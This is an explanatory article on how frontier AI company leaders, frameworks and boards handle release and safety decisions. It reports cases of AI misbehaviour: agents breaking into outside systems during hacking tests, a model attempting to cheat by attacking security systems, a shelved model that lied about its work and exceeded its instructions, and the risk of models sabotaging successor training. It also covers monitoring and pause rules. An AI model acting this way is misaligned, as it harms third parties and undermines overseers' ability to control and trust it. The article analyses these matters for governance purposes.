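# Are the leaders of AI companies ready to be responsible for safety?

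## What are the leaders of AI companies responsible for?

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is a computer program that gets its abilities from training, in which engineers run it on vast amounts of text, code and other data and adjust the numbers inside it until it performs well. Few companies can afford to train a model at or near the highest level of capability. Those that do are called frontier developers, and they include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, all of which are American or American-owned. At each company, a small group of leaders decides how capable to make a model, who may use it and what to do when it misbehaves. These leaders are the chief executive, the founders, the senior executives and directors, and any shareholder with enough votes to control the company.

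Several leaders of AI companies have said publicly that their work could end badly. *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* (Umoh) reports that in September 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI acknowledged that AI could escape human control, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay arguing that companies must slow their most powerful models so that safety work can catch up. In November Alexandr Wang, who heads Meta's AI work, wrote that he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", meaning AI systems that build their own successors with nobody setting limits. *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) covers the post and the uproar that followed. People who say such things and keep building have clearly taken on some responsibility, though it is less clear what kind or to whom they owe it.

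### Who the leaders are

Dario Amodei was still Anthropic's chief executive in November, according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026). His sister Daniela Amodei is president and chairs the board. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, lists the other directors as a co-founder of Netflix, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors, the head of the drug company Novartis and a venture capitalist, with one seat empty. Anthropic filed in October to sell shares to the public. Its prospectus gives Dario Amodei and six others 50.1% of the votes, according to Wise's *Anthropic IPO Live* (2026), although a separate trust elects most of the directors.

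Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, but outsiders can infer less from that title than they could a year ago. Greg Brockman, the president and a co-founder, took over day-to-day operations as other executives left, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, a newsletter that draws on reporting by The Verge. In August, Brockman called the chief revenue officer to tell her that her time at the company was ending, according to The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity*.

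Google DeepMind, the AI unit of Google's parent company Alphabet, no longer has a chief executive of its own. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded it, gave up the title on August 5 to become the unit's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs daily operations as senior vice president and oversees the Gemini models. According to *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026), he reports to Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive. Hassabis is still involved in strategy. Pichai told staff that the new post would let him concentrate on "shaping the future of AGI" (9to5Google, 2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.

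Meta's chief executive is its founder, Mark Zuckerberg. Wang, 29, serves under him as chief AI officer and head of Meta Superintelligence Labs. The two men said on a podcast that the group grew out of one phone call between them, an account that Witman (2026) retells in *A 44-minute call and a memo*.

SpaceXAI is the former xAI. Elon Musk, the chief executive of SpaceX, folded it into the rocket company some months before October 2026, according to *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (Chu, 2026). On October 4, he said he would rename it SpaceXSI after President Trump pushed for the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (Reuters, 2026). *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump’s AI order* (Constantin, 2026) adds that he set no date for the change.

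### What they decide

A safety decision is a choice about a model, or about an incident involving one, when serious harm is at stake. Leaders make five main kinds of safety decisions, which arise roughly in sequence as a model is developed and used.

The leaders of AI companies decide whether to train their models further. More data and computing power usually produce a more capable model, and dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers, tend to come with useful ones. By the time a test reveals a dangerous ability, the model already exists and a thief could copy it.

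Leaders decide on internal use, which means running a model inside the company before, or without, a public release. Staff may use it to write software, look for flaws in the company's own systems or do research towards the next model. Outsiders rarely hear of this choice because internal use involves no public launch. Lichtenberg reports that Zuckerberg wants customers, not self-improving AI, to get the bulk of the available computing power, which is a view about internal use as well as business.

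A company can release a model to a few vetted customers, sell access to everyone through its own servers, or publish the model's weights (the numbers that define it) for anyone to download. This choice affects the next decision, which is whether to restrict or withdraw the model if it turns out to be dangerous. The company can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers, although doing so will anger customers, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

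Outsiders need to know why a model was late before they credit anyone with caution. They often read a late release as a cautious one, and Wang encouraged that reading when he cited Meta's decision to hold back its Muse model for months as evidence that leaders still have choices. Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro was also months behind its target in August, but Nolan lists that delay among the company's troubles, along with the loss of senior researchers.

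Finally, when something goes wrong, leaders decide whether to tell the victim, the authorities and the public, in what order, how soon and in how much detail. The company usually knows first, and disclosure usually hurts it. Developers publish safety frameworks, which are rules on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do if they find them. These rules are meant to settle some of the five choices in advance, but someone still has to apply them.

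### Four things "responsible" can mean

In a hypothetical case, a developer wants to test how well its new agent, an AI system that takes actions on a computer by itself, can hack. Engineers build a practice network of dummy machines and tell the agent to break into one, but a contractor has left the network connected to the internet. The agent finds a real payroll company's server, breaks in and copies the records of forty thousand employees. The developer's chief executive hears about it the next morning.

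Some of her duties come with the post. She had to make sure someone competent checked the network before the test, and now she has to stop the agent and warn the payroll company. Duties like these apply to her before anything goes wrong, and they will apply to her successor from the first day.

Moral blame is about past conduct, and it depends on what she knew, what she could have found out and what she could have done. If an engineer wrote to her two weeks earlier that nobody had checked the connection, and she told him to go ahead because the launch was close, she deserves a good deal of blame. If instead she paid for an independent inspection and the inspector lied, she deserves little or none, but her duty to warn the payroll company is just as strong.

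Accountability is a duty to explain one's decisions to someone who can judge them and impose consequences, such as a board that can dismiss the chief executive. Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty for harm or a breach of law. If the payroll company sues the developer and wins, the developer pays. Whether a court could make the chief executive pay personally is a harder legal question. Nobody can sue, fine or dismiss the agent, so all four kinds of responsibility fall on people and companies.

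A person can be responsible in some of these four senses but not in others. If the board replaces the chief executive the week after the break-in, the new chief executive is not to blame for it, but the board can ask her to explain how the company is handling the aftermath and dismiss her if her answers are poor. A founder who overrode the engineer's warning and holds most of the votes is very much to blame, but may have nobody to answer to. An outside adviser who talked the engineers into skipping the check shares the blame without holding a post at the company. A retired co-founder who once signed a personal guarantee for the company's debts may have to pay the damages, even though he has no job there, did nothing wrong and doesn't have to explain the test to anyone. When people say that a chief executive who has apologised "took responsibility", they could mean any of the four senses or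 none of them.

### Accountability to whom?

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor has to explain and justify her conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. His later work separates this mechanism from accountability as a virtue, the habit of being open and willing to answer for one's actions. A leader can have the virtue without being subject to the mechanism, or the reverse.

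Wang's post in November drew more than 8 million views in half a day. Jon Favreau, President Obama's former chief speechwriter, called it madness, the broadcaster Megyn Kelly demanded action, and Wang wrote again to explain what he had meant. On a generous reading, the episode comes close to meeting the definition, because Wang explained himself, his critics passed judgement, and Bovens accepts informal consequences such as bad publicity. But Wang had no obligation to answer and could stop whenever he liked. His critics could not demand Meta's records or remove him. The same limits apply to an interview with a magazine or a friendly podcast.

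A second difficulty is finding the right person to question. In a 1980 article about public officials, the American political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands", meaning that so many people contribute to what an organisation does that no one seems answerable for the result. In the break-in, each contributor can truthfully say that the others did more: the contractor left the connection, an engineer started the test, a manager set the deadline, a security team never looked, and the chief executive approved a plan that didn't mention networks.

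Thompson proposed judging each person by what he or she contributed, and excusing those who acted in ignorance or under compulsion. He rejected putting all the blame on whoever is at the top, who may not have known of the fault or been able to prevent it. He also rejected blaming only the organisation as a whole, because that excuses every individual in it. A person's share of the blame does not vanish because other people have shares. Nor does ignorance excuse someone who was careless about staying informed, so a chief executive who arranges her company so that bad news never reaches her is still partly to blame.

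At frontier developers, responsibility is divided among many people at the top as well as lower down. If a Gemini model did serious harm, Kavukcuoglu could point out that he reports to Pichai, Pichai that he relies on the people who run the unit, and Hassabis that he gave up operations in August. Altman and Brockman could shift responsibility in a similar way. When one founder holds the votes, everyone knows who could have stopped a release, but it is much harder to find a forum that can make him answer for it.

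### What it would mean to be ready

Journalists tend to treat the fitness of these leaders as a matter of character. VandeHei (2026), in *How to think about the AI gods*, boils a book by the reporter Kevin Roose down to three portraits: Amodei the survivalist, preoccupied with the history of the atomic bomb; Altman the seller, whose purpose is a mystery; and Hassabis the scientist, in a race he did not want. The portraits may be accurate. An outsider has no good way to tell, and people with excellent motives make terrible decisions. It is more useful to define readiness by conduct. Leaders are ready to the extent that they

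1. understand the risk;
2. tell the truth about it;
3. act on warnings at a cost to themselves;
4. keep promises when keeping them is expensive;
5. accept someone who can refuse them.

Understanding matters because a leader who misjudges a danger will also misjudge every trade-off against it. Outsiders can check leaders' understanding against their predictions and any test results they say would change their minds. Altman, Amodei and Wang have acknowledged grave risks. When a mathematician at Anthropic used the company's Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, Wang described the rival's model as "an alien mind that we don't understand", Lichtenberg reports. Scientific distinction does not guarantee foresight. Hassabis shared a Nobel Prize, yet by VandeHei's account he was deeply sceptical of scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably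 as developers add data and computing power; his two rivals bet on them and gained a large lead.

Leaders' truthfulness matters because only the company can see a model it has not released. Directors, regulators and customers mostly rely on what leaders tell them, so a false report can make several checks fail at once. We can test leaders' truthfulness by comparing what they said at the time with the documents and testimony that surface later.

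The third item requires a sacrifice, because anybody will heed a warning that requires none. Umoh argues that a warning must at some point lead to a decision about what the company will do differently. Very large sums weigh against such a decision. Meta expects capital spending of $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026, and its finance chief warned that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms", as Witman reports. Jeff Dean, who left Google in August to found a company of his own, said that working outside a public company leaves room for choices that are not purely in its financial interest. A company that slows down alone may well hand the lead to a less careful rival, and Amodei's essay relies on a version of this objection by making his proposed limits depend on the whole industry. But a leader with no intention of slowing down would say the same thing. So the evidence to look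 for is a sacrifice that a company can make without its rivals' agreement, such as holding back one finished model or publishing one embarrassing report.

Leaders' promises should be checked separately because leaders ask staff, customers and legislators to rely on them, sometimes in place of a law. A promise that was easy to make is useful only if the company still keeps it when a competitor's launch is a week away. Checking is almost clerical work. A reviewer compares the original promise with the current version, notes the date of every change and looks at what the company did in between.

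The main reason to want someone who can refuse a leader is that a leader could pass on all four counts and still be wrong. Leaders also change jobs, and anyone who trusted Google DeepMind because Hassabis ran it had to reconsider on August 5. Founders have a serious counterargument, which is that extra votes protect long-term work, including safety, from impatient investors. But founders can use the same votes to resist investors who are worried. Anthropic's filing creates five classes of common stock and offers the public only one. In *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) says this arrangement borrows from Zuckerberg and Musk. Anyone assessing a company has to establish who can refuse the leader, on which of the five decisions, and whether the leader can remove that person afterwards. Even a person with that power may be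 timid or may owe the job to being agreeable, so the most convincing evidence is a case where a leader disliked a refusal and obeyed it.

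## Who inside each company decides whether a model is released?

At OpenAI, the chief executive decides whether to release a model or names someone else to decide. Anthropic has shared the decision between its chief executive and a safety officer. At Meta, a leadership team decides, and at Google DeepMind, an internal governance body does. SpaceXAI has published a test score that a model must reach but has not made clear who signs off. The staff who test for dangerous abilities mostly give advice. OpenAI's rules are the easiest to follow from start to finish because it has set out its procedure step by step and published a good deal about one difficult case.

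### One release from test to launch

The procedure comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers three kinds of dangerous ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research itself. It deals only with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The difficult case is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026.

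OpenAI first runs automated tests, having decided in advance which scores would suggest a model has become dangerous. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, because a determined attacker would look for ways around refusals. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The company worried that Astra might have seen the answers during training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had come to light more recently. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested it on a hardened web browser, and it broke out of the browser and ran commands on the computer underneath.

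OpenAI next compares the results with two thresholds. A model at the High threshold would make existing kinds of attack much easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical threshold could create a new kind of threat, so OpenAI also needs safeguards while it is still developing the model. For hacking, Critical means roughly that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI makes what it calls a holistic judgement about whether a model has reached a threshold, rather than deciding automatically from a score. On August 7 it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. By September 1 it had concluded that Astra was Critical, the first of its models to get that label.

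Staff then write a report on the safeguards. It lists the ways severe harm could occur, the protection against each, the evidence that the protection works and the risk that remains. For Astra, the evidence included attempts to trick the model into helping with forbidden hacking. Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other defences, such as software that watches accounts for signs of abuse, would have to catch the remaining attempts, about one in twelve. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking tasks and left them a way to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

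The reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones. OpenAI's top executives choose the group's chair and appoint its members for one-year terms, which they can renew. OpenAI expects the group to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. The group has one power of its own, to settle doubtful cases about whether the framework applies to a model.

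The chief executive, or someone he designates, then makes the final decision and accepts the remaining risk. He doesn't have to wait for the group's advice. OpenAI made this explicit so that nobody could read the rules as letting the group "filibuster" a launch. The board's Safety and Security Committee can then review the decision, and the board can reverse it. But a launch doesn't need the committee's approval, so it goes ahead unless directors intervene.

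A release decision is often a decision about who gets which abilities and when. OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra's safeguards good enough. It released the model first to a limited set of organisations, with paying customers to follow within days, and gave only a small group of trusted testers its strongest hacking abilities, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

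OpenAI's 2025 framework did not specify what safeguards would be adequate for a Critical model. OpenAI had promised to halt development of any such model until it had specified them, and it expected to update the framework before a model reached that level, but Astra reached it first. OpenAI paused some of its training, strengthened its defences, described them in blog posts and declared them sufficient under the 2025 text. The defences may well be good, but the company that wanted to release Astra was also working out, under time pressure, how much protection was enough. A year earlier, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman (2025) had objected that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance that OpenAI had to reach, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

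### The rules at the other companies

Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, a senior employee responsible for making sure the company follows its own safety policy. The company promised to appoint one in the first version of that policy, in 2023, and repeated the promise in later versions, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, the officer approved decisions to train or release models, received reports that the company was breaking its rules and passed serious cases to the board. When a model came near a danger threshold, the officer and the chief executive made the final decision together. The officer has a stronger position than anyone on OpenAI's advisory group because the officer takes part in the decision itself.

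In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder. A co-founder can probably say no to Dario Amodei more easily than a hired compliance manager could. But Kaplan also has a founder's interest in the company's success, and a bank would not normally choose a chief risk officer with that interest.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on July 8, the fifth version of the year. Anthropic describes its governance commitments as similar to those in the earlier policy, but the decision-makers now apply a different test. Under the first version, the company had to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next danger level. It now publishes Risk Reports, in which it explains whether the benefits of training or releasing its models justify the risks. It also separates what it plans to do alone from what it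 thinks the whole industry should do, and it will not promise to meet the industry-wide standard by itself. Weighing benefits against risks gives a chief executive more room for judgement than checking whether a required safeguard exists, and makes it harder for an outsider to prove that he broke the rule.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 requires a safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe enough to use, for any model that reaches one of its danger levels. An internal governance body must find the safety case adequate before general release. Under Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, a leadership team reviews an assessment of the remaining risk and can approve the model, demand more testing or require more safeguards. Neither document identifies the individual who would make the final decision.

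In its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, SpaceXAI, then called xAI, provided for risk owners, people responsible for particular dangers. It allowed release only if the model lied less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models stay honest under pressure. Outsiders can check a number like that, and most companies don't offer one. But a model that lied 49% of the time would pass, and xAI did not make clear who could block a model that met the threshold but was dangerous in some other way.

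The table compares the rules. The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI describe the 2025 documents, which later revisions may have changed. The Anthropic entries on who recommends and who decides come from version 2.2.

| Company | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule | Must it publish exceptions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (version 2, April 2025) | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a person he designates | Board | Only when it lowers safeguards because a rival has released a dangerous model |
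| Anthropic (version 3.4, July 2026) | Staff who assess capabilities and safeguards | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board, through its general powers | It publishes its reasoning in Risk Reports, with redactions |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Staff who prepare the safety case | An internal governance body | Not specified | No clear rule |
| Meta (February 2025) | Research and product teams, with other reviewers | A leadership team | Not specified | No clear rule |
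| SpaceXAI (August 2025, as xAI) | Risk owners for particular dangers | Not specified | Not specified | No clear rule |

The last column matters most when the adviser and the decider disagree. Suppose the Safety Advisory Group recommended against a launch and Altman went ahead. OpenAI would have to record the group's reasoning internally, and an employee could ask for a summary of its recommendation. For a major launch, the company would also publish its own reasons for releasing the model, but it would not have to tell the public that the group had objected. A stricter rule applies if OpenAI lowers its safeguards because a competitor has released a dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must then say so publicly, keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's and share evidence that they are.

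### Does internal use pass the same gate?

A model usually passes a lighter check before staff use it than before customers do. Under OpenAI's framework, a model at the High threshold for biological weapons needs protection against misuse before release, but only security against theft and tampering during development inside the company. The rule for hacking is stricter, because OpenAI must also have safeguards against the model itself misbehaving before large-scale internal use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written in 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, applies to internal use only "in some cases", where the concern is a model getting around human oversight.

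In July 2026, some OpenAI staff were using a model built to work on long tasks when it failed in ways that the company's existing tests had not covered. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring and then restored access for some staff. Internal use was therefore serving as another test, which is a reasonable way to discover faults, provided that the model can't do serious damage in the meantime.

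That summer, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this form of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI also changed who can stop a run. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out the company's new rules. Automated monitors watch powerful models whenever the models use tools in reinforcement learning or in tests. If a monitor detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects these teams to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

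This rule reverses the burden of proof that applies to OpenAI's releases, where someone has to persuade the chief executive to hold a model back. During training, staff have to show that it is safe to continue, and they can stop without his permission. The monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors.

OpenAI has since moved more of its checks earlier. For Astra, it added a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use", in which a bad result should keep staff from using the model at all. On September 28, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It was still writing the framework that would make this a rule.

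Google DeepMind extended its safety cases in September 2025 to large-scale internal use of models that can do advanced AI research. Anthropic's Risk Reports are meant to cover the danger that a model sabotages work inside the company, for example by interfering with the training of its successor. In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic also says it thinks that once AI can automate most AI research, developers will probably need controls to stop insiders, "up to and including the company's CEO", from misusing the models. Few executives have proposed limits on their own access to their company's product, but Anthropic has not promised to meet this industry-wide standard alone.

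### How the rules compare with other industries

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the published rules of 12 companies with risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. It scores each company on 65 weighted criteria, with supporting quotations and suggestions for improvement. The criteria cover four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance, which includes who makes decisions and who checks them. A company that adopted all the best practices found among its peers would score 75% for identifying risks, 54% for analysing them, 47% for reducing them and 39% for governance. The study gives the overall score as 54%, which is the average of the four, so the areas seem to count equally.

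Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18% overall and 20% for governance. The study acknowledges that low scores may be natural in a young industry, and nobody yet knows how to measure some of the risks. Low governance scores are harder to excuse, because a company can set up an audit committee or appoint a chief risk officer, as banks do. Governance also had the widest gap between the median company and the best practice already in use in the industry, at 55 percentage points.

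The median score among the 12 companies for having an executive risk officer was zero. Anthropic scored 75% because it has a Responsible Scaling Officer, and Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 scored 25% each for mentioning a related role. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit, meaning staff who check whether colleagues follow the rules and who report separately from them. A company with neither may still have excellent safety researchers, but they are likely to report to the same executives who want to launch the model.

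A go/no-go rule states in advance which results block a release and who may approve one. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies avoided such firm rules. They used phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" even about pausing development, and they left unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The criticism about the final decision applies less to OpenAI than to the others, since its framework gives that decision to the chief executive. But OpenAI's standard for safeguards is vague, because two honest people could apply "sufficiently minimize" to the same model and reach opposite conclusions.

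The paper scored documents, and it lists as limitations that written commitments may not match practice and that it judged whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. Practice could differ greatly even under identical rules. If two companies both had OpenAI's rules, but one chief executive had overruled the safety group on five of ten launches and the other had never done so, both companies would get the same score. Written rules also can't show whether a tester felt free to report a bad result, whether the group had two weeks or one evening to read the evidence, or whether a manager quietly dropped a doubtful model before the group met. Practice can also be better than the rules, and OpenAI's decision in September 2026 may be an example.

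### The model OpenAI did not release

On September 28, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to the model it had launched that month. OpenAI had planned to add it to ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex, in October. The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, according to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), but researchers had raised concerns during internal testing.

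Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was more deceptive, and did not always tell users the truth about what it had or hadn't done. It also overstepped its instructions, continuing tasks without asking permission and sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

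It is hard to tell which bar that was. OpenAI's framework tracks three dangerous abilities, and deception isn't one of them. But before releasing a very capable hacking model, the company has to show that the model won't cause severe harm on its own, and evidence of deception weakens that case. If GPT-6.1 Astra was at least as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra, which seems likely, the Safety Advisory Group could have found its safeguards inadequate under the existing rules. Alternatively, OpenAI's executives may have decided that the model was too unreliable to sell, even though no rule required them to hold it back. The difference matters for the next launch, because executives can change their minds about reliability without having to explain an exception to a rule.

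Jain explained the tests in public, but she may not have made the decision. Under the framework, it belonged to Altman or someone he had designated, possibly Greg Brockman, who runs daily operations. Jain's published remarks describe what the model did, but not what the Safety Advisory Group recommended, whether anyone senior argued for release, or whether the board's committee took part. Without those facts, outsiders cannot tell whether a leader accepted a refusal he did not want or readily agreed with his staff.

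Even so, this is better evidence of caution than a delay with no stated cause. OpenAI gave up the launch and said why, although it had a finished model, a launch date weeks away at most, and competitors who had not promised to wait. But the safety problem was also a commercial one, since customers don't want an assistant that lies about its work and exceeds its instructions. That limits how far the case can be generalised. OpenAI's leaders would face a harder test with a model that helped terrorists but pleased ordinary customers.

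The wait was also short. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* (2026), so the delay was perhaps a month or two. The company had said in September that it would focus on making future models safer rather than on rescuing GPT-6.1. On November 18 it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides its precautions into three stages. During research, it contains models in isolated environments. Before and during internal use, it tests their alignment, meaning whether they behave as people intend, and monitors them closely. On release, it adds protection against large-scale misuse and misbehaviour.

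A model such as GPT-6.2 Astra is supposed to go through those stages, but knowing them does not establish who approved it or how close the decision was. OpenAI may have fixed the faults that stopped GPT-6.1, or it may have accepted more of them the second time. Finding out would require comparing the two models on the same tests for deception and exceeding instructions, and reading what the Safety Advisory Group recommended about each.

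## Can a board or a trust overrule the chief executive?

A company's directors normally appoint its chief executive and can dismiss her, so in principle they can overrule any of her decisions about a model. Among the five companies, only OpenAI's directors have publicly tried to overrule their chief executive. They dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. Five days later he was set to return, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were giving up their seats.

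### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2023 the nonprofit's board still controlled the business that sold ChatGPT. The directors had a duty to the nonprofit's mission of building AI that benefits humanity. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no board seat or vote. The board had six members, and four votes were enough to dismiss the chief executive. Altman and Greg Brockman held two of the seats. The other four belonged to Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

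On November 17 those four directors fired Altman. Their statement gave one reason, that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and no examples. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned the same day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took over temporarily. Microsoft heard the news only shortly before the public did.

Investors spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. The directors negotiated with him, then on Sunday night hired another interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, who had run the video site Twitch. Within hours Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group at Microsoft. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to join them, as Gioino (2026) recounts in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*. Murati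 signed it, as did Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Many signers also had money at stake, because Altman's departure put in doubt a planned sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

Late on November 21 OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined him. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024, after the law firm WilmerHale had reviewed the affair for the new board. The firm concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

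People often describe these events as a revolt by safety-minded directors, and Gioino writes that safety concerns were reportedly part of the reason. WilmerHale found that the decision came from a breakdown in trust, not from worries about product safety or the pace of development. The two accounts overlap because directors who can't rely on what the chief executive tells them can't judge whether his products are safe. Former directors have since testified in court that Altman misled them.

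### A right to dismiss and the means to make it last

The board's dismissal of Altman failed, although no court reversed it, because OpenAI could not operate without employees who were free to leave. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power, held a licence to its technology and was offering jobs to its employees. Altman could have rebuilt much of the company at Microsoft within months, leaving the directors with OpenAI's name, charter and offices.

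The directors would also have had a better chance of making the dismissal last if they had lined up a successor, prepared their largest partner and shown the staff some evidence. They may have had legal reasons for saying so little, but employees had nothing to weigh against their loyalty to Altman and the value of their shares. Even a well-prepared board might have lost, because a dismissal lasts only if enough of the people who do the work accept it and the company's partners are not ready to fund a replacement.

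Gioino describes a paper in which Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School compare OpenAI's directors with those of Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it accepted independent directors who chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 these directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. Unilever lost more than $20 billion in market value over the following months, and in 2022 it gave the partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream, which the directors had tried to prevent. Fried thinks OpenAI's directors also achieved the opposite of what they wanted, because Altman stayed while the directors and researchers most concerned about safety left.

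Fried's comparison is a fair warning about tactics but a weaker argument against giving directors the power to dismiss a chief executive, since nobody knows how OpenAI would have behaved if the board had done nothing. If directors never use that power because it might backfire, the chief executive has no reason to listen to them.

### OpenAI's safety committee

In October 2025, OpenAI finished restructuring its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all of the corporation's directors.

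Public benefit status protects directors who give up profit for safety, but it seldom forces them to. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, lists three things directors must balance: the financial interests of stockholders, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the company's stated public purpose. Delaware law does not rank them. Only stockholders can sue over the balance, and at a listed company they must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A member of the public harmed by a model could not sue on this ground.

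OpenAI's agreements with two state attorneys general, Rob Bonta of California and Kathy Jennings of Delaware, go further. States supervise charities, so OpenAI had to satisfy both attorneys general before it could restructure. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that OpenAI promised to put safety and security ahead of financial considerations when making decisions about safety and security. The agreements also rely heavily on the board's Safety and Security Committee and its chair, Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. Kolter and Bonta are the only people named in the California agreement.

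The committee has four members. When OpenAI made it independent in September 2024, The Decoder listed its members as Kolter, D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's general counsel. Altman had been a member earlier that year but stepped down. Under the 2025 agreements, Kolter sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. He can attend all the company board's meetings and receives its safety information. The other three members sit on both boards.

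Descriptions of the committee's power differ. According to The Decoder, in 2024 the committee could delay a release together with the full board. Kolter told O'Brien that it could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". The strongest terms, which Delaware published in 2025, allow the committee to require safeguards, up to halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. If Altman wanted to launch a model and the committee refused, the Delaware terms would be the ones that matter, because an attorney general could hold OpenAI to them.

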